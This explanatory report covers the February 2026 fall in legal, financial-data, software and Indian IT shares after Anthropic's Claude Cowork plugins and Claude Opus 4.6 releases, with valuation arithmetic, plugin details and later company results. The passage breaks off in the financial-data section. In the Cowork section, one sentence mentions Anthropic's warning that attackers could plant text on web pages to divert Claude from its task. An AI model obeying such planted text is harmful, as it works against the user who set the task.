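# The February 2026 fall in legal, financial-data, consulting and Indian IT shares over fears of AI

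## What was released, who fell, and why a forecast can move a share price

In February 2026, shares in companies that sell legal research, financial data, consulting, outsourced office work and IT services fell steeply in North America, Europe and India. Investors feared that artificial intelligence would soon do some of the work these companies charge for. Several of the worst days followed product releases by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Traders call it a selloff when many holders sell at once and prices fall sharply.

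On Friday 30 January, Anthropic made the first and small release, a set of add-ons that fit Claude to particular office jobs (*Customize Cowork with plugins*). By Tuesday shares in legal publishers and data companies were falling on both sides of the Atlantic, and Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) cited investors who blamed the add-ons. The selling reached India the next morning (Dutta, 2026, *Indian IT Stocks Plunge as AI Disruption Fears Spread*). Anthropic released a stronger model on 5 February (*Claude Opus 4.6*). Indian IT shares then had their worst week in more than ten months (Kumar M and Mandayam, 2026), and on 23 February IBM shares had their worst day since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). American software shares recovered a little on the 24th, when Anthropic announced partnerships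 with some of the companies whose shares had fallen (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026, *US software stocks climb Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*).

| Date (2026) | Event | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Anthropic releases plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work | 11 plugins | Anthropic |
| 3 February | Legal, data and professional-services shares fall in North America and Europe | LegalZoom down 19.7% | Reuters |
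| 4 February | The fall spreads to the Nifty IT, the National Stock Exchange of India's index of large IT companies | Index down 5.87% | Dutta |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases the Claude Opus 4.6 model | About 144 rating points ahead of its nearest rival on a test of professional work | Anthropic |
| 12–13 February | Indian IT shares fall a second time | Nifty IT down 8.2% over the week | Kumar M and Mandayam |
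| 23 February | Anthropic publishes a post on modernising COBOL, an old programming language common on IBM machines | IBM down 13.2% | Thomas |
| 24 February | Anthropic announces business tools and partnerships | S&P 500 software and services index up 1.4% | Cherian and colleagues |

Reports of the same day can differ because journalists often wrote before trading ended. *Anthropic's AI plug-ins shake India's staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%* (Kumar M and Tandon, 2026) reported a 6.3% fall in Indian IT shares on 4 February while the session was still running. Indian trading ends before New York's begins, so an Indian fall often follows American news of the previous day. The Nifty IT lost another 4.7% on 24 February (*IT rout drags Indian markets*, Business Recorder, 2026), but that session had closed before Anthropic made its announcements in the United States.

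Shares in business software makers fell in the same weeks. Singh and Ahmed of Reuters reported on 5 February that the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January, two days before the plugins were released. The roughly 140 companies in one software fund lost $1.6 trillion in value between the start of the year and 27 February, according to Dow Jones' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* (2026).

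### Claude Cowork and its plugins

Claude Cowork is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using files and other software instead of only answering questions. Anthropic already sold Claude Code, an agent for writing and analysing software, and noticed that programmers were using it for almost everything else. The launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), presented a version for people who do not program, built on the same foundations with a simpler interface. The team reportedly built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*).

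A user picks a folder on the computer and sets a goal. Claude draws up a plan, reads, edits and creates files in that folder, and reports on its progress. Anthropic's examples were everyday tasks, such as making a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots or drafting a report from scattered notes. Claude asks before taking a significant step, but it can delete files if instructed to, and it may misread the instruction. Anthropic also warned that attackers could plant text on web pages to divert Claude from its task.

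The company released Cowork as a research preview, an early version intended partly to learn how people would use it. At first only subscribers to plans at $100 or $200 a month could use it. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got access on 16 January, and those on business plans on 23 January. The Windows version came out on 10 February, so Cowork still ran only on Apple computers on the day LegalZoom lost a fifth of its market value.

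A plugin is a bundle of instructions, commands and data connections that adapts Claude to one kind of job. It can include skills, which are written directions for a type of task, and connectors, which link Claude to outside software. In an example from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026), a salesperson's plugin pulls leads from the firm's customer database. A plugin can also include slash commands, which are typed shortcuts that start a set routine, and sub-agents, which are versions of Claude with a narrower role and their own access rights.

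The plugins consist of ordinary files. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* for Claude Code describes a plugin as a self-contained folder and a command as a text file with light formatting. A plugin therefore adds no new AI model. It gives Claude written instructions for office work and access to stored documents.

Anthropic gave away eleven of these plugins, which its staff had built and used. Ten covered sales, finance, marketing, law, customer support, product management, data analysis, biology research, personal productivity and searching a company's documents, and the eleventh helped users make their own plugins. Any paying Claude user could install them, again as a research preview, and anyone could copy and rewrite the files. Each plugin was stored on one user's machine, though Anthropic planned to add proper sharing across a company later. But Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for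 enterprise, said in Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* that customers could "delegate entire projects".

Few people expected the legal plugin, which reviews documents and flags risks, to take much business from anyone by itself. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, reported that investors did not yet see it as a game-changer, but took the launch seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had helped to change how people write software over the previous year. They quoted Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc: "While today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." The plugins released on 30 January already covered all three. Shareholders could reasonably be alarmed that Anthropic needed only a folder of files, on top of a model it had already built, to enter each new office trade.

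Anthropic had added ten plugins by 24 February, for tasks such as reviewing deals, analysing portfolios and preparing material for new employees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts new AI tools weeks after legal plug-in spurred market rout* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* reported that companies could now run private plugin catalogues, and that new connectors gave access to data from FactSet, MSCI, S&P Global and London Stock Exchange Group. One of the customers who spoke at the launch was Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, whose shares had had a record one-day fall three weeks earlier.

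### Three ways of earning

Legal publishers and financial-data companies sell access to proprietary data, which is information a company owns or has edited and a rival cannot simply copy. Thomson Reuters owns the Westlaw legal database, and FactSet and London Stock Exchange Group supply financial data. The fear is that an AI agent could replace the search screens, summaries and drafting tools that customers also pay for, even though the companies would still own the data. A company's exposure then depends on how much of the subscription price is for the data and how much is for the tools. The connectors of 24 February can be read as good or bad news for these companies, because Claude still has to get the data from its owner, but the customer may no longer need to open the owner's software.

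Other companies sell software by the seat, charging a customer for each person who uses it, so their revenue depends on the customer's headcount. Anthropic itself charges $20 per seat a month for the Team plan in its *Claude Cowork*. At that price a customer with 100 users pays $2,000 a month. If AI lets 70 people do the same work, the bill drops to $1,400, even though the software is as good as before and the customer has not switched to a competitor. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, told Reuters on 3 February that AI tools threaten per-user pricing because they let businesses do more with fewer staff.

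Consultancies, outsourcing companies and IT-services companies sell people's hours. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum for a defined piece of work, which the supplier calculates largely from the hours it expects to spend. The Indian companies also earn a margin from labour arbitrage, which means doing the work in a country where wages are lower than in the client's.

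Indian IT firms rely on billing for their staff's hours, and AI competes with that labour. Ambrish Shah, an analyst at Systematix Group, told Kumar M and Tandon of Reuters that enterprises which adopt Claude for important coding work may depend less on large vendor teams, "squeezing billable hours and margins". Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) similarly promoted AI as a way to automate work that used to require "armies of consultants". In mid-September Dugar, also of Reuters, still described Indian IT as especially vulnerable because of its reliance on billable hours, with the index down about 21% for the year.

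### Why a price can fall while profits hold

Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, found price drops of roughly 20% to 40% at many leading software companies, although most firms in the sector had met or beaten analysts' forecasts. Singh and Ahmed noted that Thomson Reuters lost a further 5.6% on 5 February, the day it raised its dividend and reported earnings largely in line with estimates. Shares can fall like this without bad results or panic because of how investors value them.

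A share is a claim on the cash a company will generate for its owners, next year and in every year after that. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, so an investor marks down each year's amount by a discount rate, the yearly return the investor requires for holding the share. Let C be next year's cash, r the discount rate, and g the rate at which the cash grows from then on. The value today is

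V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

and, provided g is smaller than r, this endless series adds up to

V = C/(r − g).

Suppose the discount rate is 8% and expected growth is 4%. The value is C divided by 0.04, or 25 times next year's cash. If a product launch then leads investors to expect 3% growth, the divisor becomes 0.05 and the value falls by 20%, to 20 times next year's cash. A company still expected to generate $100 million in cash next year would fall in value from $2.5 billion to $2 billion.

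Most of the value comes from cash expected far in the future. With the first pair of rates, next year's cash makes up less than 4% of the total, the first five years about 17% and the first ten about 31%. One good quarter is therefore weak evidence about most of the value. Ben Snider, chief US equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, told Singh and Ahmed that near-term results were important signals of resilience but "in many cases insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

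A small cut in expected growth can cause a large fall in a share's value. With a discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 4%, cutting expected growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point lowers the value by 14%, the fall Reuters reported for RELX on 3 February. (The rates are illustrative, not estimates for RELX.) The slowdown can also be years away. Dennis Dick of Stock Trader Network told Cherian and colleagues that much of the disruption was "probably years out yet". If growth stays at 4% for ten years and then drops to 3%, the value today still falls by about 14%, compared with 20% if growth drops immediately.

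A higher discount rate lowers the value of a share just as slower growth does. If r rises from 8% to 9% and growth stays at 4%, the value is again 20 times next year's cash. McMullan seems to have meant something like this when he spoke of an eroding "visibility premium", the extra that investors had paid for revenue they thought they could foresee but had become less sure of. A share price alone does not show whether the discount rate or expected growth changed.

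Dow Jones reported that companies in the software fund traded at about 19 times their expected earnings for the next twelve months in late February, down from a peak of more than 47 times in 2022. Most of that decline came before the plugins were released. The fund lost 20% in the first two months of 2026, so if earnings forecasts did not change, the multiple was about 24 at the start of the year.

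A forecast helped push prices down on 23 February. The software index touched a ten-month low after Citrini Research published a scenario for 2028 in which AI displaces software, layoffs follow and unemployment reaches 10.2%. The scenario was probably not the only cause, since Anthropic published its COBOL post the same day and investors were also weighing its new security tool.

The formula has limits, some of which matter for this selloff. It assumes that growth and the discount rate stay constant forever, which is not true of any real company. Its result also becomes very sensitive to both rates as growth approaches the discount rate. With a discount rate of 8%, a company is worth 100 times next year's cash if growth is 7% and 50 times if growth is 6%. If the two rates are equal, the formula gives no answer. For fast-growing companies, analysts therefore forecast the cash year by year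 for a while and apply the formula only to later years. A company that grows more slowly may also need to invest less, which leaves more cash for its owners and offsets part of the lost value.

The formula also assumes that the company lasts forever, which is a more serious gap given what investors feared. If the same company, with growth of 4%, stops producing cash after ten years, it is worth about 8 times next year's cash instead of 25. Investors who give this outcome a chance of a little under 30%, and otherwise expect business as usual, would value the company at 20 times next year's cash, the same 20% fall as before. They can therefore mark the share down by a fifth while thinking that the company will most likely be fine.

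The formula also leaves out investors who sell for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. "Stocks go down enough then that creates negative momentum, and then other people sell," Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke. Singh and Ahmed reported that market participants attributed those weeks' volatility in shares, commodities and digital assets to investors with borrowed money who had to unwind their positions fast. Such investors may have had no view about legal software when they sold.

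## Legal publishers and legal software: Thomson Reuters, RELX, Wolters Kluwer and LegalZoom

The four largest falls in Reuters' report on trading on 3 February were in the shares of companies that sell to lawyers, or to people who would otherwise hire one. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and London-based RELX owns LexisNexis, both big databases of court decisions and legal commentary. Thomson Reuters also owns Reuters News, so the reporters were covering their own parent company. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company, sells information and software to lawyers, accountants, hospitals and compliance departments. LegalZoom sells legal services online, mainly to small businesses and individuals. Investors blamed the falls on Anthropic's legal plugin, a fairly modest product.

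### What the legal plugin does

Anthropic wrote the plugin for in-house legal teams, the lawyers a company employs to handle its own contracts, privacy duties and disputes. According to Anthropic's product page, *Legal*, a team starts by writing a playbook, a settings file that holds the company's negotiating rules. For each major type of clause, the playbook gives a standard position, an acceptable range, and the terms that should send the contract to someone more senior. For example, a company might prefer to cap its liability at one year's fees, accept up to two years' fees, and require its chief lawyer to review anything higher.

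The user then uploads a contract and types the review command. Claude compares each clause with the playbook, flags it green, yellow or red, and suggests redlines, which are edits marked on the draft for the other side to accept or refuse. In the example, Claude should accept a liability cap of one year's fees, point out that 18 months is more than the company prefers but within its range, and refer unlimited liability to the chief lawyer.

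A company without written rules gets a weaker review. The command's instructions, in Anthropic's *contract review*, direct Claude to tell the user that there is no playbook and offer to help create one. If the user continues without one, Claude must compare the contract with widely accepted commercial standards and label the review as based on them. Such a review leaves out the company's own priorities, which are much of what an in-house lawyer brings to a negotiation.

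Another command sorts non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which companies sign before discussing business with each other, into three colours. According to Unfiltered Bits' *Claude Enters the Legal Market*, green means a standard agreement that can go ahead, yellow means there are specific points to settle, and red means the agreement needs a full legal review. Anthropic also warns that licensed attorneys should review everything the plugin produces, with no exception for agreements marked green, so a team that follows this advice saves reading time but still needs a lawyer.

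The remaining commands are smaller. One checks the status of the company's agreements with a supplier. Another writes daily briefings or briefings on a particular topic or incident, and a third drafts standard replies, such as to someone who asks what data the company holds about them.

The plugin had no database of case law. According to Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes the blog LawNext, it could connect to Slack, Box, Egnyte, Jira and Microsoft 365, which hold a company's own messages, files and tasks. Anthropic offers help on its page to "organize precedent research", but the team has to supply the precedents. A lawyer who wants to know how courts have read a clause still needs Westlaw, LexisNexis or a similar service. Claude can name cases from its training data, but someone has to check that each case exists and that the court decided what Claude reports.

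A trademark lawyer at the firm Reed Smith wrote of the plugin that "none of this is groundbreaking". More than 15 years earlier, the lawyer had set up filters that flagged letters from the US trademark office, so that a standard email to the client was ready as soon as a letter arrived.

### The falls of 3 February

Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal* put Thomson Reuters' fall for the day at 16%. That figure is preferable to some others that date from before the close. Reuters reported a fall of nearly 18%, and *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reported one of more than 17%, to 123.21 Canadian dollars (US$90.06), at 11:56 in New York. The 22% fall in Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* covers five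 days.

The figures for the other three companies are clearer. Morningstar and Reuters both report falls of 14% for RELX, which was heading for its worst day since 1988, and about 13% for Wolters Kluwer. LegalZoom closed down 19.7%.

These losses followed a long decline. Thomson Reuters had fallen about 22% in 2025, and during Tuesday's trading it was down 33% for 2026. Excluding Tuesday's fall, it had lost around 18% in the first five weeks of the year. By the evening of 2 February it was therefore roughly 36% below its level at the start of 2025, and most shareholders had probably not yet thought much about a legal plugin. RELX had almost halved from its February 2025 peak after Tuesday's loss, which implies that it was already down about 40% before then. Morningstar traced investors' worry about AI's effect on the three publishers to the summer of 2025, when the feared competitors were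 start-ups such as Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms.

Adam Shine, an analyst at National Bank of Canada, had cut his target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week. Marchese reported two reasons. One was that investors were turning their attention to the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The other, the only one related to Thomson Reuters' products, was that investors had become more cautious about whether customers would keep needing traditional software licences.

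RELX's 14% fall is hard to explain by the plugin alone. Morningstar estimated that legal business brings in 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters, but only 10% to 13% at RELX and Wolters Kluwer. If profits are a fair guide to value, the 16% fall at Thomson Reuters equals a little over a third of the value of its legal business, while the fall at RELX exceeds the value of the entire LexisNexis legal business. Some investors may also have thought less of RELX's fraud checks, scientific journals and trade fairs. The legal business may also be worth more than its present profits suggest, since it has been growing faster than the rest.

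LegalZoom's fall is the hardest of the four to explain, because the plugin is for in-house lawyers and LegalZoom's typical customer has no lawyer. Richard Tromans, the legal-technology strategist who writes Artificial Lawyer, took the fall as a sign that investors were selling the whole sector without assessing each company. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments in Toronto, made a similar point to Reuters about Thomson Reuters: "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later."

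### The threat to growth, and the defence of owned data

The more careful sellers were worried about Thomson Reuters's growth, not that lawyers would cancel Westlaw. Marchese saw the danger in the workflow software that the company sells around its database, which reviews contracts, drafts documents and routes them. These tools were a major part of the company's growth plans. Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, had told investors in November that spending on generative AI would exceed $200 million in 2025 and again in 2026. Morgan Stanley analysts led by Toni Kaplan wrote that most investors they had spoken to were "overwhelmingly bearish" on the share because they doubted that the legal segment could keep up its growth against specialised AI tools. On that view, Thomson Reuters shares could be worth less even if the company kept every Westlaw subscriber, since a modest cut in long-run growth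 is enough to reduce a share's value by a sixth.

Ambrogi also wrote that many legal software companies buy access to a model from Anthropic or a rival, add instructions and a convenient screen (the trade calls this a wrapper), and sell the result to lawyers. In Ambrogi's account, these companies had assumed their model supplier would stay neutral. With the plugin, Anthropic was for the first time selling the model, the wrapper and the workflow together, directly to those companies' customers. A legal department can also rewrite the plugin without waiting for a vendor to add a feature.

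Some of those customers sounded receptive. Mark Allen, who directs legal operations at the property company Zillow, said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) that legal teams pay a lot for what insiders call "glorified prompts". He also said that many large companies already pay for Claude or a competing model across the whole business, and that the money does not come out of the legal department's technology budget. The alternative can therefore look free to the person deciding whether to renew a contract-review tool.

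Sheena Ferrari, who used to run legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, was doubtful about the plugin. Ferrari would have to hire someone to set it up properly, and thought specialist vendors had more and better connections to other software, on which they had spent millions of dollars. Jenn McCarron, who did the same job at Netflix, had a mixed view. McCarron thought automatic NDA sorting was ahead of what most large legal departments were doing, although vendors already offered it. But Cowork helps one employee at a time, and McCarron did not consider it a platform for a whole department. Few people in this debate are disinterested. McCarron co-founded Contracts.ai, and Bloomberg Law itself sells legal research tools.

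Tromans gave the fullest defence of the publishers. He called them "legal data fortresses" because they have spent decades collecting case law and contracts and making them searchable, and nobody else can easily copy the result. Plain contract review has little in common with such a library. Tromans also thought that law firms prefer established suppliers, and that most already had agreements with more sophisticated AI companies and no strong reason to drop them. He expected the companies hurt to be makers of basic contract-review tools, most of which are not publicly listed.

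Morningstar reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its analysts said the plugin had nothing to do with legal research, the core of the legal business at Thomson Reuters and RELX, and they left their fair value estimates unchanged for all three publishers. The size of the falls surprised them because it implied that investors had still been paying for extra growth from AI, even after a year of declining share prices. But Morningstar says in the same note that its own estimates assume generative AI will help legal growth at these companies. Investors who sold on 3 February could reply that they doubted this assumption.

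The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of work. Owned data is a strong defence for work that requires the law, such as researching a question, writing a brief or checking whether a higher court has overturned a decision. It does little to protect a publisher when the task needs only a company's own documents, such as checking a supplier's contract against the company's playbook. All of the plugin's main commands are for this second kind of work. So Tromans was probably right that Westlaw would not lose its subscribers to the plugin, and the sellers were probably right that Thomson Reuters would find it harder to charge for contract review.

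The publishers' data looks strongest for citations. Lawyers sign what they file in court, so they have to be able to open and read each authority they cite. A legal database returns the judgment itself, with an editor's notes on how later courts have treated it, which a model working from memory cannot do reliably. However, the judgments are mostly public documents, and the publishers own only the editing and the links between cases. Their advantage weakens if a competitor connects a model to a free collection of judgments and lawyers find that good enough.

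Andy Wishart, chief product officer at the contract-software company Agiloft, did not see Anthropic's February plugin as a direct competitor but expected more to follow from Anthropic, and perhaps from OpenAI or Microsoft. Winston Weinberg, chief executive of Harvey, said the release had not changed his company's strategy. On Thomson Reuters' results call on 5 February, analysts pressed Hasker on how the company would protect its legal business from new challengers, according to *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy* (Balakrishnan, 2026).

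### From the February partnerships to Claude for Legal

On 24 February, three weeks after the fall, Anthropic announced connections between Claude and LegalZoom, Harvey and Intapp, which makes software for law firms and other professional firms. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) attributed that day's calmer market to the signal that Anthropic meant to work alongside existing legal software. The change was more in tone than in capability, because the plugin that had frightened investors was still available for free.

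The larger release, Claude for Legal, came in May. Ambrogi, again in LawNext, counted more than 20 new connectors and 12 new plugins. Nine of the plugins cover practice areas: commercial, corporate, employment, privacy, product, regulatory, intellectual property, litigation and AI governance. The others are for law students, legal clinics and finding tools that other users have built. Each plugin begins with an interview in which Claude asks the team about its playbook, risk limits, house style and who has to approve what. This partly fixes the February plugin's dependence on a file that somebody had to write first.

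Anthropic's May release also added much of the access to legal sources that had been missing in February. Claude could now search Midpage, Trellis and Legal Data Hunter, which claims more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions. AI Productivity also lists CourtListener, a free archive of American court decisions. It reports that Claude gives a source for each citation, so users can check it, and that every output remains a draft for a lawyer to review. These collections lack Westlaw's decades of editing, but Morningstar's reassurance in February that the plugin had nothing to do with legal research does not apply to the May release.

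Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also has a connector that links Claude to CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant for lawyers. It has rebuilt CoCounsel on Anthropic's technology, so a lawyer can use Claude through CoCounsel without seeing it, or open Claude and have it call on CoCounsel. Both companies have something to sell in either case, but they compete over which product the lawyer opens first.

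Ambrogi thought the vendors were betting that they were better off inside Anthropic's system than outside it. He called the February plugin "relatively modest" in retrospect and the May release the main event. Anthropic told him that legal professionals had become the most engaged Cowork users of any office profession, which helps explain why the May release was so much larger. Thomson Reuters is also developing its own language model, Thomson LLM, perhaps because its supplier is becoming a rival and it wants a second source.

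### Results since February

Company results give a partial test of the fears over AI. Thomson Reuters (2026) published its third-quarter results on 3 November, and Wolters Kluwer (2026) published its nine-month update the next day. *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (Koopman, 2026) covers RELX's first nine months, and StockStory's *LegalZoom's (NASDAQ:LZ) Q2 CY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) covers the quarter to June. Organic growth, which RELX calls underlying growth, excludes the effect of acquisitions, disposals and exchange rates.

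| Company | Fall on 3 February | Latest revenue growth | Forecast for 2026 | Source for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 16% | 10% organic, third quarter | Unchanged for its three main segments | Thomson Reuters |
| RELX | 14% | 7% underlying, nine months | Unchanged | Koopman |
| Wolters Kluwer | 13% | 6% organic, nine months | Unchanged | Wolters Kluwer |
| LegalZoom | 19.7% | 6.6% in total, second quarter | Revenue cut from $820 million to $800 million | StockStory |

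Thomson Reuters' legal segment had revenue of $788 million in the third quarter, up from $721 million a year earlier, with organic growth of 9%. Morgan Stanley's pessimistic investors had expected this figure to weaken. The whole company's 10% growth slightly overstates the underlying trend, because revenue from one-off transactions grew 23% while recurring revenue, 88% of the total, grew 8%. Operating profit fell 22%, mainly because the year-earlier figure included a gain from selling a stake in another business. Free cash flow, which can vary considerably from quarter to quarter, fell 23% to $408 million because the company paid more tax and spent more on investment.

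News reports said Thomson Reuters had raised its forecast as well. trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) gave the new growth range as 8.5% to 9%, up from about 8%. At least part of the increase comes from a change in what the company counts. It sold 51% of its printing business on 1 October and removed the whole business from the forecast, which raised the average because printing was growing more slowly than the rest. The guidance for the three segments that earn most of its revenue, including legal, is the same as in August, and the company has not forecast faster growth in legal work. Hasker did say that third-quarter growth and margins had beaten the company's expectations.

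The same report shows that Reuters News revenue rose 12%, helped by fees for using its articles to train AI. This is a small piece of evidence that owned content is valuable.

RELX's legal revenue rose 10% in the first nine months of 2026, faster than in any of its other divisions. It had risen 9% in the same period a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *RELX reaffirms FY outlook*, so growth picked up slightly in the months after the selloff. Koopman attributed the growth to law firms using more of the company's AI research tools. In April, RELX's *Trading Update* (2026) had similarly credited growth to products that combine the company's own content and data with new technology. These are the workflow products that investors had feared for, and so far customers are buying them.

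In the first quarter, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported 7% organic growth in recurring revenue and a 5% fall in other revenue. Cloud software, nearly a quarter of total revenue, grew 14%. Print brought in only 4% of revenue, but its decline took 1.3 percentage points off the company's growth, more than any visible effect of AI.

These figures are evidence against a rapid loss of customers, but much weaker evidence about long-run growth. Most of the publishers' revenue comes from subscriptions, so a customer who decided in March to drop a contract-review tool may still have been paying for it in September. Anthropic released Claude for Legal in May, so July to September was the first full quarter in which lawyers could use it. Koopman made the same reservation about RELX, saying the longer-term threat from AI rivals "has yet to be tested". A real sign of trouble would be legal growth falling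 from 9% or 10% to 6% or 7% over several quarters while the other divisions held up.

Share prices now partly support the publishers' case. Thomson Reuters closed at about US$108 or $109 on 2 February, judging by Marchese's midday figures. On 4 November it traded at $118.78, about 9% higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters Surges 6.4% in a Single Session to $118.78* (2026). Over two days, the share had dropped 8.3% after the third-quarter results, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Thomson Reuters (NASDAQ:TRI) Shares Down 8.3% After Earnings Miss*, and then regained most of the loss without any obvious news. A fall that large on the day the company reported 10% growth suggests that investors have not settled on what it is worth.

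RELX traded at 2,954 pence on 22 October, after a low of just over 2,000 pence in February, according to BÖRSE ONLINE. Its price on 2 February was probably around 2,500 pence, working back from Reuters' figures, so the share had recovered the whole fall and stood roughly 10% to 20% above that price. It was still 30% below its record of 4,205 pence. RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) shows that the company bought back nearly 84 million shares, between 4% and 5% of the total, from 2 January to 21 October. Buying at the low prices was a good deal for the remaining holders if the selloff was a mistake. Wolters Kluwer's November update reassured investors and its share continued to recover, according to Drimble's *Wolters Kluwer legt solide kwartaalrapport voor* (2026).

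LegalZoom has had a much worse year, apparently because of AI. Revenue rose in the second quarter, but in August the company cut its forecast for the year and the share fell another 13.9%. Management blamed Google, which now puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Fewer people click through to LegalZoom from ordinary results or advertisements, so each new customer costs more to win. CFi.CN's *LegalZoom二季度利润率大幅提升搜索流量下滑是主因* (2026) reported that subscribers were down by 63,000 from a year earlier, to 1.89 million, and that the company was cutting 13% of its staff. Walen's *LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Issues Earnings Results, Meets Estimates* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $195.15 million, slightly above the company's forecast of $194 million. On 10 November Citigroup cut its target price from $6.00 to $5.50, and the figures in Byerly's *Citigroup Issues Pessimistic Forecast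 for LegalZoom.com (NASDAQ:LZ) Stock Price* (2026) imply a share price of about $4.70.

Investors who sold LegalZoom in February over fears of AI therefore had some justification, although the harm management describes came through online search, not AI contract review. LegalZoom has no large library of case law, and it depended on new customers finding it through Google. It is now trying to reach them in other ways. Partners such as PayPal and Adobe brought in 11% of new orders in the second quarter, up from 4%, and LegalZoom has made its services available in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. AI-related traffic grew 250% from the previous quarter, though it may have started from a low level.

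## Financial data and analysis companies: FactSet, Morningstar, London Stock Exchange Group and their peers

FactSet, Morningstar and London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) own far more data than LegalZoom, but their shares still fell on 3 February. They sell information to banks, fund managers and other investors, mostly by subscription. One subscription often covers both data and tools, so outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue comes from each.

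### What the subscriptions pay for

Some of the data is close to compulsory. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 needs a licence from S&P Global, which runs the index. A company that issues bonds pays S&P Global or Moody's for a credit rating, because many investors' rules require rated bonds. A lender asks Experian for an applicant's credit file, and a trader needs live prices from the exchange. A fund whose rules require a rating cannot use an AI model's assessment instead, even if the model judges borrowers better than Moody's does.

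Customers also pay FactSet, LSEG and S&P Global for software that analysts use to find companies that meet certain criteria, compare their figures, fill in spreadsheet models and draw charts for reports. An AI agent can attempt each of these steps.

American listed companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where anyone can read them for free. Data companies copy the figures into a standard form, so their customers are paying for accuracy and saved labour. An AI model that read filings reliably could do the same job.

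The companies differ in how much they rely on each kind of product. Osipovich and Dummett report in *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow* that S&P Global sells oil-price feeds and insurance analytics as well as ratings and indices. LSEG made a costly acquisition of Refinitiv to compete with Bloomberg's data terminals. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, sells bond and mortgage data and trading signals drawn from Reddit posts. FactSet describes its platform as combining its own data with clients' data and third-party sources. FactSet is probably the most exposed of the large companies, since an AI agent connected to several data sources can also combine them.

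### The falls of 3 February

FactSet closed down 10.5% and Morningstar 9%, according to Reuters, although eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) gave 8% for Morningstar. Reports differ more on the London shares. Reuters reported falls of 6% to 12% for LSEG, Experian and two others, while Osipovich and Dummett, writing the next morning, reported a 13% fall for LSEG. Cottrill Research's *Is the Strong Reaction to Anthropic’s Move Into Legal Overhyped?* also gave 13% for LSEG, and 7% for Experian.

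S&P Global lost more than 10% that day, while MSCI, which sells indices, and Intercontinental Exchange each lost more than 5%. Moody's also fell, according to O'Connell of the Oasis Group. The fall was more sudden for S&P Global than for Thomson Reuters, whose shares had been falling for a year. S&P Global's shares had risen more than fivefold in the decade to 2025. After Tuesday's loss they were down about 10% for 2026, and nearly all of that decline came in the one session.

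The plugins of 30 January do not explain these losses well. The legal plugin had little to do with financial data, as Osipovich and Dummett pointed out. The finance plugin was for a company's own accounts department. Anthropic's *Finance* lists the plugin's tasks: preparing journal entries, reconciling the ledger with bank balances, closing the books at month-end, explaining why figures differ from the previous period, and testing financial controls for auditors. The plugin competes more with accounting software, such as Sage Group's, than with FactSet. (Sage fell 10%, according to Cottrill Research.) Anthropic had also been selling a version of Claude for financial services since July 2025, so its interest in the industry was already public.

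Michael Werner, an analyst at UBS, told Osipovich and Dummett that the market had "cast a very broad net" and that a company's shares could fall even if it was only on the periphery of the risk. That seems right for 3 February, when S&P Global and LSEG, whose businesses include ratings, indices and exchange prices, lost about as much as FactSet.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a second fall

Investors had a better reason to sell two days later, on Thursday 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and promoted it for financial research. Advisor Perspectives' *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could use company data, regulatory filings and market information to produce an analysis that would normally take a person days. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) showed a first draft of a report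 on a possible acquisition, work that it said would take a senior analyst two to three weeks.

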